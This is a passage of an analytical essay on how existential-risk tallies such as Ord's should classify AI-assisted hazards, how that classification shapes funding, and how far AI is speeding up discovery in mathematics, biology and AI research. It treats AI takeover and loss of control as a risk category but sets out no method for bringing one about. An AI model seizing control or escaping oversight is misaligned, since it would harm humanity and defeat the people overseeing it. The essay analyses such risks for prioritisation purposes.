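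A grid of three origins and six means would need 18 probabilities, most of them for events on which there is hardly any evidence. Ord had trouble defending one figure for unforeseen risks, and here he would need three. Support theory also suggests that an author who judges 18 cells separately is likely to end up with too high a total. A grid seems worthwhile for a research team that wants to study the overlap, but it would probably give readers of a popular book a false impression of precision.

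### An order of precedence

A cheaper solution is to keep a single list and decide which row comes first when a catastrophe fits several. The author could put AI takeovers in the AI row, then assign everything else to its means, and leave whatever remains in the unforeseen row. Or the AI row could take everything that needed AI. Applied to the invented grid, these rules give:

| Row | Only takeovers go under AI | Everything that needed AI goes under AI |
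|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 2% |
| Other named means | 3.5% | 3% |
| Unforeseen | 2.5% | 1% |
| Total | 19% | 19% |

Neither list double-counts or leaves gaps, and both describe the same world, but the unforeseen row is two and a half times as large in one as in the other. Under the rule that puts only takeovers under AI, case B counts as a pandemic and case C as unforeseen. Case E goes in its technology's row if there is one, and otherwise in the unforeseen row. Under the other rule, all three go under AI.

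Doctors have long used a rule of this kind. When somebody dies of several things, the World Health Organization asks for the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading directly to death. For an accident or an act of violence, it is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. If an old man falls, breaks his hip, and dies of pneumonia, the underlying cause is the fall. The statistics therefore count each death once, and recording the start of the chain draws attention to what somebody could have prevented.

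The medical rule starts the chain with something that happened to the patient. If a smoker dies of lung cancer, the underlying cause is lung cancer, not smoking or the invention of the cigarette. The closest equivalent in a tally is the act that puts humanity in danger, such as releasing a pathogen or seizing control. On this reading, a hazard doesn't belong in the AI row just because AI discovered it. A takeover belongs there even if the system uses a pathogen, while cases B, C and E go to their means or to the unforeseen row.

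That order seems better for a tally like Ord's, because it fits his arithmetic for AI and doesn't require judging whether people would have made the same discovery alone. The drawback is that the other rows don't show AI's part in them, just as a list of diseases doesn't show the part smoking plays. In the invented example, 3 points of risk that needed AI are spread over three other rows and not labelled as involving AI.

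### Two lists

Health statisticians keep track of smoking by listing risk factors separately from causes. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much illness and death there is in the world and why, has both lists. Its latest edition, GBD 2023, came out in *The Lancet* in October 2025.

*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) presents the exclusive list, which assigns each death to one of 292 causes. The companion paper, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* (2025), measures harm in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. The world lost about 2.80 billion of them in 2023, and the researchers attribute 1.27 billion (about 45%) to the 88 risk factors on the other list. A stroke in a smoker with high blood pressure appears once among the causes but can count towards both smoking and high blood pressure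 among the risk factors.

Deaths by cause can be added up because each death is assigned to only one cause. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* attributes 33 million of the 61 million deaths in 2023, or 54%, to the ten leading causes. Deaths by risk factor can't be added this way because one death can be attributed to several risk factors, which is also why attributable fractions can sum to more than 100%.

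The same thing can be on both the main list of causes and the list of risk factors. An article on the WHO's figures in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, *A szívkoszorúér-betegség maradt a világ legnagyobb gyilkosa, milliók halnak bele* ("Coronary heart disease remains the world's biggest killer, millions die of it"), reports that diabetes is the sixth leading cause of death. It also names diabetes among the factors behind the 9.5 million deaths from heart disease. AI would likewise have a row for takeovers in the main list and an entry among the risk factors for all the risk it adds.

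This works well for the difficult cases. Case B goes in the main list as a pandemic, and the order of precedence determines where cases C and E go. AI's contribution to all three also appears in the list of risk factors. For case E, removing AI also means removing what it would have published years before the attack.

Mixing the two kinds of list can lead to double-counting. In October 2026 a commission of 35 leaders from various fields used data from the Global Burden of Disease study to publish a list of 17 threats to health for the rest of the century. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the list includes obesity, high blood pressure and smoking as well as natural pandemics, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI. Obesity raises blood pressure, so some of the same lost years could count towards both, and anybody who wanted a total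 would have to correct for that. The mixture may do no harm for the commission's purpose, since its stated aim was to encourage action, not to rank the threats.

CNN gives the potential loss from malicious AI as about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, similar to the figures for obesity and natural pandemics. The obesity estimate rests on a great deal of data, but there has never been a malicious AI event on a global scale. This lack of data is the main weakness of copying the two lists for existential risk. Epidemiologists can compare smokers with non-smokers, but nobody can compare a century with advanced AI to one without it, so AI's entry among the risk factors would be a judgement about an imaginary world.

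Readers may also add figures that overlap. On the invented numbers, if AI prevented no catastrophes, it would have 10% in the main list and 13% among the risk factors. A hurried reader could easily add these and report a 23% risk from AI. An author can make this mistake less likely by printing the lists separately and stating beside the 13% that it already includes the 10%.

Even so, two lists seem best for a general tally. The main list can stay as short as Ord's, and the second needs entries for only a few factors, such as AI and great-power war. Two lists require far fewer estimates than a grid and, unlike an order of precedence alone, keep AI's contribution visible.

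## How the choice of category affects priorities

Many people use a tally to decide where to put their money or careers, and the simplest approach is to start with the largest row. If enough of them do this, moving a hazard from one row to another also shifts attention and funding.

Ord gives 10 percentage points to AI, 3.3 to engineered pandemics and 3.3 to unforeseen risks. Suppose that half of each of the last two comes from AI-assisted hazards, meaning those that AI helped people to discover or build. (Ord gives no such split, and the half is only for illustration.) If a funder divides $100 million among the three rows in proportion to their size, the result depends on how the tally's author counts:

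| Row | Size, counting by means | Money | Size, counting by origin | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 points | $60m | 13.3 points | $80m |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3 points | $20m | 1.7 points | $10m |
| Unforeseen | 3.3 points | $20m | 1.7 points | $10m |
| Total | 16.7 points | $100m | 16.7 points | $100m |

If pathogens that AI helps to discover are counted as AI risk instead of pandemic risk, AI's share of the total rises from 60% to 80%, and the budget for pandemics falls by half. This happens even though the total risk is the same and nobody has learned anything new about pathogens.

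Spending doesn't closely follow the size of the risk estimates in a tally. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts philanthropic spending at $6–10 billion a year for climate change and $1 billion for preventing pandemics. Yet Ord's risk estimate for engineered pandemics is 33 times his estimate for climate change. Donors have other good reasons to care about climate change, which can do enormous harm without ending civilisation.

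The size of a row in the tally has more influence on people who focus on existential risk, but even they rarely set priorities by it alone. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness (how little money and how few people already go towards them).

How neglected a hazard looks also depends on its category. If an author moves AI-designed pathogens to the AI row, the risk in the pandemic row halves, but all biosecurity funding is still counted there. Pandemics then look like a smaller risk with just as much funding, while the pathogens in the AI row look neglected because only AI specialists seem to be working on them. Both impressions are misleading, because a system that detects new viruses in wastewater works whether or not AI helped design them.

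### Comparing measures instead of rows

A funder can avoid these problems by asking how much risk each measure would remove for the same money or effort. The answer doesn't depend on the labels. On the numbers above, consider two measures that cost the same:

- AI safeguards that prevent a fifth of all AI-assisted hazards outside the AI row would remove 0.2 × (1.67 + 1.67) = 0.67 points.
- Biosecurity that prevents a fifth of all engineered pandemics would remove 0.2 × 3.33 = 0.67 points.

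If the author counts by origin, the first measure reduces only the AI row, while the second reduces the AI and pandemic rows equally. Each measure still removes 0.67 points.

A funder who pays for both gets slightly less than the sum, because both measures reduce the risk from AI-assisted pandemics. If they work independently, 80% of that risk survives the safeguards and 80% of the remainder survives the biosecurity, which leaves 64%:

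| Source of risk | Before | Removed by both measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemics | 1.67 points | 0.60 points |
| Other engineered pandemics | 1.67 points | 0.33 points |
| AI-assisted unforeseen hazards | 1.67 points | 0.33 points |
| Other unforeseen hazards | 1.67 points | none |
| Total | 6.67 points | 1.27 points |

The simple sum would be 1.33 points. The gap is small here but grows as the measures become more effective. If each prevented half of its hazards instead of a fifth, together they would remove 2.9 points, while the simple sum would be 3.3.

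The size of a row sets only an upper limit on how much risk a measure can remove. A programme that prevents 1% of AI takeovers removes 0.1 percentage points from the largest row in Ord's table, less than a sixth of what either measure above removes. The reply to the argument from row size therefore seems right in principle, but a funder who applies it has to know how well each measure works, and there is often even less evidence about that than about the size of the risk.

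A larger total doesn't necessarily make these measures more valuable either. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and argues that, under a range of assumptions, high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simplest version, every century has the same value and carries the same risk. Removing 0.67 percentage points from a total of 1 in 6 eliminates 4% of this century's risk, which is worth 4% of one century's value. If the total were 1 in 3, the same reduction would be worth only 2%, because humanity would probably not last long afterwards. This affects how much to spend on existential risk as a whole, but not the choice between AI and pandemics, since a point removed from either is worth the same.

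### What labels still influence

Labels matter because people start with a category and ask what to do about it, rather than starting with a complete list of measures and a probability for each.

80,000 Hours covers AI-designed pathogens in two places, with different recommendations. To stop pandemics, its guide recommends sequencing the genetic material in waste water, stockpiling protective equipment, sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light, and producing vaccines quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* recommends legal liability for AI developers, licences for the most advanced systems, export controls on chips, models that refuse dangerous requests, restricted access to some abilities, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Any of these might stop the same attack, but someone who read only one page would miss about half of them.

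The category also affects whom an author asks for an estimate. AI specialists know what models can do, and virologists know how hard it is to grow a virus. Neither group is reliable on its own, and virologists predicted the results of the Active Site trial even less accurately than the other forecasters.

Governments also assign responsibility by category. An AI regulator can test models but probably can't stockpile masks, and the reverse is probably true of a health ministry. If each assumes that AI-designed pathogens are the other's job, neither will prepare for them. This is most likely in case C, where AI finds a kind of hazard that nobody had named and that no ministry exists to handle. 80,000 Hours points out that scientists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. A government that waits until a hazard has a name before assigning responsibility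 for it may have little time left. It would be sensible to make some body responsible in advance for hazards that fit no other category.

### Large leftover rows and broad work

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird drew a practical conclusion from the size of the "other" and "unforeseen" rows. At the time, 80,000 Hours recommended seven problems. Four were specific: AI, biological risks, nuclear security and extreme climate change. The other three were global priorities research (the study of which problems matter most), building the effective altruism movement, and improving how institutions make decisions.

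Aird thought these three would be among the best ways to deal with the two leftover rows, because they help people notice and handle many different risks. Ord gives "other" risks 20 times the probability of either nuclear war or climate change, and unforeseen risks 33 times. Aird suggested that if Ord is roughly right, people should perhaps put more emphasis on broad work and less on nuclear security and climate change. Ord's own recommendations include horizon scanning, a systematic search for new risks, but none specific to any of his five "other" risks.

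Aird added that Ord's numbers mainly measure scale. They don't show whether anyone can make progress or whether there are jobs to apply for. This matters because it is hard to know whether a better-run institution would have prevented a disaster that nobody can describe.

Aird's conclusion still holds under counting by origin if one asks which risks broad work can reduce, and not just how large the leftover rows are. Counting by origin cuts the unforeseen row in the illustration from 3.3 points to 1.7, which appears to weaken Aird's argument. But a team that scans for new hazards can look for those that AI might discover as well as those that people might, so its work is just as useful as before.

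80,000 Hours has since removed all three broad problems from its list. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that ranking ways of solving problems against the problems themselves was always difficult. The organisation still considers the work very important and covers it in its career reviews. This is a reasonable way to organise the list, but a reader who looks only at the list will no longer find general preparation for unknown hazards. The closest remaining entry is about using AI to improve decisions.

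### AI catastrophes without loss of control

Another argument for changing priorities concerns hazards that involve AI but not an AI takeover. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* was a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Assuming that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, by 2070, the essay estimates a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one through other AI-related routes. The other routes include engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes more likely or more severe.

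The calculation starts with forecasts from Metaculus in May 2023:

1. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible for such a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 17%.
2. The essay divides this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, which gives 26%.
3. It attributes 35% of these catastrophes to loss of control and 65% to other routes, after considering how fast AI improves, how intense the competition is, and whether the systems are aligned.
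4. It judges that humanity would fail to recover from about 63% of the first group and 35% of the second.

The first step is doubtful because the "failure-mode" wording of the Metaculus question seems to exclude most misuse of obedient systems, yet the essay assigns 65% of the result to routes that consist largely of such misuse. Forecasters have since lowered the 46% to 25%, which would cut both final figures by nearly half.

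The essay's conclusion depends on the ratio between the two figures, which the first step doesn't affect. The writers based this ratio on their own judgement, and they acknowledge that they had little time to test their claims. But even if the other routes carried only a third as much risk as loss of control, they would deserve serious attention.

Whether these routes are neglected also depends on how many people work on them. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other AI risks. These figures support the essay, but they too depend on the choice of category. The essay's suggestions include stronger agreements on biological weapons and an end to policies of launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Specialists in biosecurity and arms control already work on problems like these, and most of them would not appear in a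 count of people who work on AI.

The essay's most convincing point is that some of this work needs people who understand both AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy already made grants in both fields, so it was well placed to support that work.

### How funders and AI companies classify hazards in 2026

In July 2026, the 80,000 Hours website menu listed loss of control, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics first among its core problems. Catastrophic AI misuse was in a second group, called "emerging priorities". 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* describes pandemics as a danger that AI may make worse, and AI misuse as the creation of dangerous new weapons. Case B, in which people use AI to design a pathogen, therefore fits both entries. This overlap does no harm in a list of problems to work on, because nobody adds the entries up.

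The page on AI misuse also quotes Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks, as a sign that AI might help people discover something catastrophic. This is fair if readers remember that the figure also covers hazards people find without AI. In the illustration above, only half of the figure would belong under AI misuse.

Coefficient Giving has separate programmes for AI and biosecurity, and it classifies AI-assisted pathogens by means. When its biosecurity team invited proposals in 2026, Coefficient Giving named the possibility that AI could help people to develop new biological weapons as one of the reasons. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the amounts:

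| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168m | $351m | On track for over $1bn |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m so far |

In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave 5.4 times as much to AI as to biosecurity. If it had divided its money in proportion to the rows in the illustration, the ratio would have been 3 to 1 when counting by means and 8 to 1 when counting by origin. The actual ratio is between the two, but that doesn't show how the funder chose it. The organisation says it puts impact ahead of the amount of money it moves.

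Labels on individual grants can be misleading. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a list of grants from July 2025, includes a $2.32 million grant to the organisation Global Shield under the label "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", although the grant is for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. Anyone who used the labels to total the funding for Aird's kind of broad work would miss this grant.

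AI companies treat biological misuse as an AI risk, which makes sense because their models are the part of the problem they control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three main categories of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first category, OpenAI treats a model that could help experts develop new weapons as more serious than one that could help novices make known ones. This covers some AI-discovered hazards. But a weapon based on unfamiliar physics would fit none of the three categories, so OpenAI could test its models thoroughly and still not look for it.

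### Whether the estimates can rank anything

All these comparisons assume that the probabilities contain some information. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June, argues that they contain very little and that ranking them makes the problem worse.

The argument depends on the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the top-ranked item's estimate to be too high. Suppose the true chance of ending humanity is 0.25% for threat A and 1% for threat B. An evaluator puts A at 2%, eight times too high, and B at 1.1%, which is nearly right. A ranks first only because of the error. If the evaluator had underestimated A instead, it would have ranked below B and would not have been prioritized.

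titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law, which means that small risks are common and large ones are rare. The estimates are usually within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction. In the median run, the estimate for the top threat was 60,000 times too high. With only ten threats, the factor was about 1,000.

The curse also makes speculative threats rank too high. In another simulation, half of the threats had estimates that were typically within a factor of 10 of the truth, and the other half within a factor of 100. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat with better evidence, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. According to titotal, Ord could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger if he also thought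 the AI estimate was much less certain.

One commenter, dan.pandori, thought the choice of parameters explained the result, because the errors were far larger than the real differences between threats. titotal then tried smaller errors and a wider range of true risks, but the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. Another commenter, Jack_S, replied that the simulation leaves out learning from evidence and practically rules out high-probability threats by assumption. The second point is true of the original parameters, which give about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. We can't learn from a simulation like this whether AI is one of the rare exceptions.

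Jack_S also doubted that concern about AI spread from one group's early mistake, since researchers with different backgrounds have reached similar conclusions. titotal thinks people concerned with existential risk have influenced each other too much for their agreement to count as independent evidence. Neither view is easy to prove, but either way, the factor of 50,000 depends on too many debatable assumptions to be used to correct anyone's estimate. The general warning about speculative threats is more robust than this figure, which titotal himself presents as highly uncertain.

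Even a severe curse doesn't always change what a funder should do. MaxReith, another commenter, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The ranking of threats changes only when some estimates are much less certain than others.

In the comparison of measures, AI safeguards and biosecurity each removed 0.67 points, however the AI-assisted hazards were labelled. But half of the benefit from the safeguards came from the unforeseen row, which covers hazards that nobody has named. If a sceptical funder divides that row by ten and leaves the pandemic row unchanged, the safeguards remove only 0.37 points, while biosecurity still removes 0.67.

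A funder doesn't have to put everything into the option that looks best. MaxReith noted that spreading people across several problems does more good if each extra person on a problem achieves less than the one before. Ben_West suggested that Coefficient Giving partly protects itself against the curse by dividing its money between different worldviews, though he doubted that this corrects for it by exactly the right amount. Jack_S argued that research is especially valuable when a risk might be very large and hardly anyone has studied it, because the findings could change what many other people work on.

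## How far AI is speeding up discovery

In the comparison between AI safeguards and biosecurity, half the benefit of the safeguards came from unnamed hazards that AI would help people find. The size of that benefit depends on how much AI speeds up discovery. People often conflate three speed-ups: AI companies improving their models faster, scientists in general making discoveries faster, and technologies that can cause a catastrophe arriving sooner. The third matters most for a tally of existential risks, and progress elsewhere doesn't always bring dangerous technologies closer. For example, mathematicians could settle hundreds of open problems without bringing anyone nearer to a weapon.

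### Mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of a speed-up because a proof needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They describe progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

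The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups of results settles one problem, the success rate is about 9%. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes 700 AI mathematics papers amid errors and questions"). He is right, because the successes alone don't show which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

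About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But the computer checks only the Lean version, whose statement may differ from the one in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives the example of a manuscript in OpenAI's collection about a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional, an omission that OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

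A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These 17 are only about 2% of the 722 manuscripts, but few people have had time to read the papers closely. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. This fits Sutherland's expectation that most of the October results will prove correct or fixable and that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

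OpenAI's most famous claims have held up fairly well. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find it, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. His team's preprint doesn't judge whether the written proof is correct, a distinction that *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) also stresses.

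In November, five outside physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. They checked whether the Lean version of the proof matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The ordinary-language proof runs to 1,147 pages, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand".

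It is hard to say how long people would have needed without AI. According to Mint, the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If so, the problem stayed open because too few people were able and willing to do very complicated work, and AI is good at relieving that kind of shortage. People were already working on Navier–Stokes, including Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Infobae.

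Few of these results seem likely to lead to new technology soon. Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work. OpenAI's claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis may be an exception. The hypothesis is a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and faster algorithms could help fields such as computational biology. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* ("OpenAI claims three scientific discoveries, Kakeya among them") reports that two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis are in the independent group examining the proof.

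### Biology

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

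According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave Claude "only high-level direction" and carried out all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so the claim of novelty concerns the repeats and a second, unknown protein. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" and said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system.

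A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. He also said his team had studied the system for four years, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* (roughly, "The truth behind the enzyme system attributed to Claude"). The team had not published its findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists had no access to records of those inputs.

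Even if Anthropic is right about all this, its work may have brought the discovery forward by very little time. If Mestre's team already had the finding, this is case D with a delay close to zero, since people would soon have published it anyway. Comparing 21 hours of searching with four years of research would also be misleading, because the Copenhagen team was presumably trying to understand the system as well as find it. The episode is good evidence that AI speeds up searches through existing data, but it does little to show that biology as a whole is moving faster.

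### AI research

AI companies have the most experience using AI in research, and their own figures are mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

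In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which may look surprising beside a figure that rose so fast. Simple arithmetic shows how the two fit together. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

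overall speed-up = 1/(1 − s + s/k)

Claude leads 26% of the company's work. If that work once took 26% of the time and now takes none, the company needs 74% of the time it used to, so it works about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people have to check what Claude does.

An independent test suggests that judgement is still a weak point for AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases and used models that companies have since surpassed, so it can't predict what AI research agents will be able to do in a year, but it does show why the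 share of tasks that AI can perform is a poor measure of how much faster research gets.

### From a discovery to a dangerous technology

The same formula applies to a weapon. Suppose a new weapon would normally take ten years to develop, with three years spent on theory and searching, four on experiments and three on building. If AI did all the theory and searching instantly, the weapon would still take seven years, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to shorten the experiments and the building as well.

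Experiments are slow partly because each result determines what to try next. Cells need time to grow, and reasoning can't make them grow faster. Manufacturing needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Getting from the discovery of fission to the first atomic bombs took seven years and an enormous industrial project. The novices in the Active Site trial met the same kind of obstacle on a much smaller scale.

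The last delay is diffusion, the spread of a technology to the people who use it. A vaccine has to reach billions of people to protect the world, but a weapon may have to reach only one group that wants to use it. Slow diffusion therefore delays the benefits of a discovery more than its dangers. Weapon developers can also skip some slow steps, such as the safety trials that drugs require.

These limits vary widely between hazards. A weapon that needs rare materials and a large factory would still take years to build even if AI found the design tomorrow. A hazard that anyone could make from ordinary ingredients would follow its discovery with almost no delay, so faster thinking matters most for hazards of that kind.

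### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known argument for a much larger speed-up comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years if companies keep scaling it up and nobody agrees to slow down. They illustrate the pace by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade, with only about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb test.

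Their argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work, grows at least 25-fold a year. The computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, and running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times as efficient.
3. At some point, AI will do as much of the thinking in research as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades. From then on, total research effort will grow at close to AI's rate.
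4. New ideas get harder to find, and adding more researchers in parallel brings diminishing returns. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, and not just ten times as much.

In the conservative scenario, companies stop scaling up training and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over a decade. This is far more than the 600-fold increase the conclusion requires, so the conclusion would hold even if growth were much slower than expected.

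The main objection is that research also needs experiments, physical labour and equipment. If the number of laboratories stays the same, each additional AI researcher contributes less. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and assume that a century of progress would take ten times as much thinking as it otherwise would, or about a 10,000-fold increase after rounding up. This is the weakest step in their argument, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can replace experiments. If some experiments have no substitute, no amount of thinking will be enough in the fields that depend on them, and a ten-million-fold increase would help those fields no more than a 10,000-fold one.

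They reply that AI could plan experiments that each yield far more, reuse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. AlphaFold's protein structures show how much AI can achieve where good data already exist. People would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, to automate them with robots.

Another reply is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. That may be a good defence of the headline claim, but it weakens the link to existential risk, because progress mostly in mathematics might produce few new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains where experiments are expensive or slow, and the evidence from 2026 fits that pattern. One release contained hundreds of mathematical results, while in biology a fast search was followed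 by human laboratory work. It seems quite possible that AI will bring a century of progress in some fields within a decade, while hazards that need long experiments arrive only two or three times as fast.

### How AI timelines have moved

When such a decade might begin is a question about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The dates vary partly because forecasters mean different levels:

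| Forecast from 2026 | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, in July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, in July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Forecasts of AI progress have moved both earlier and later. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates earlier. One measurement that supports earlier dates is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long people take to do them. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling time of about seven months for machine learning tasks. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, using a stricter standard of reliability and a different set of tasks.

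Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI, by contrast, is later than it was in 2025. Each year that passes without the milestone rules out the earliest dates, which pushes the median later even if nothing else changes, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters think AI has slowed down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are late partly because its definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert also gives only an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100, and the date of 2050 is conditional on that agreement. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). These experts may be too cautious, since the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But AI could transform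 mathematics or find a dangerous molecule long before it meets such a broad definition.

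## Whether shorter AI timelines should raise the allowance for unforeseen risk

Suppose somebody who expected powerful AI around 2060 now expects it around 2035. They might wonder whether Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is still large enough. The argument for raising it has four premises:

1. Each new technology has some chance of causing an existential catastrophe that nobody had foreseen.
2. AI will bring more new technologies within the century than people would have developed without it.
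3. The earlier powerful AI arrives, the more technologies it will bring.
4. Technologies that arrive faster are, on average, no less dangerous.

If all four hold, shorter AI timelines should raise the allowance.

Little of this is specific to AI. *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) similarly argues that human-made existential risk is already too high for humanity to survive in the long run, and that anything that speeds up technology in general, including quantum computers, would make matters worse. The paper also gives the counter-argument that quantum computers might help people reduce existential risk. This reasoning is so general that it would also count against better universities, so it matters how much the allowance should rise, as well as whether it should.

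### Drawing balls from an urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known case that new technologies carry a risk of disaster. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

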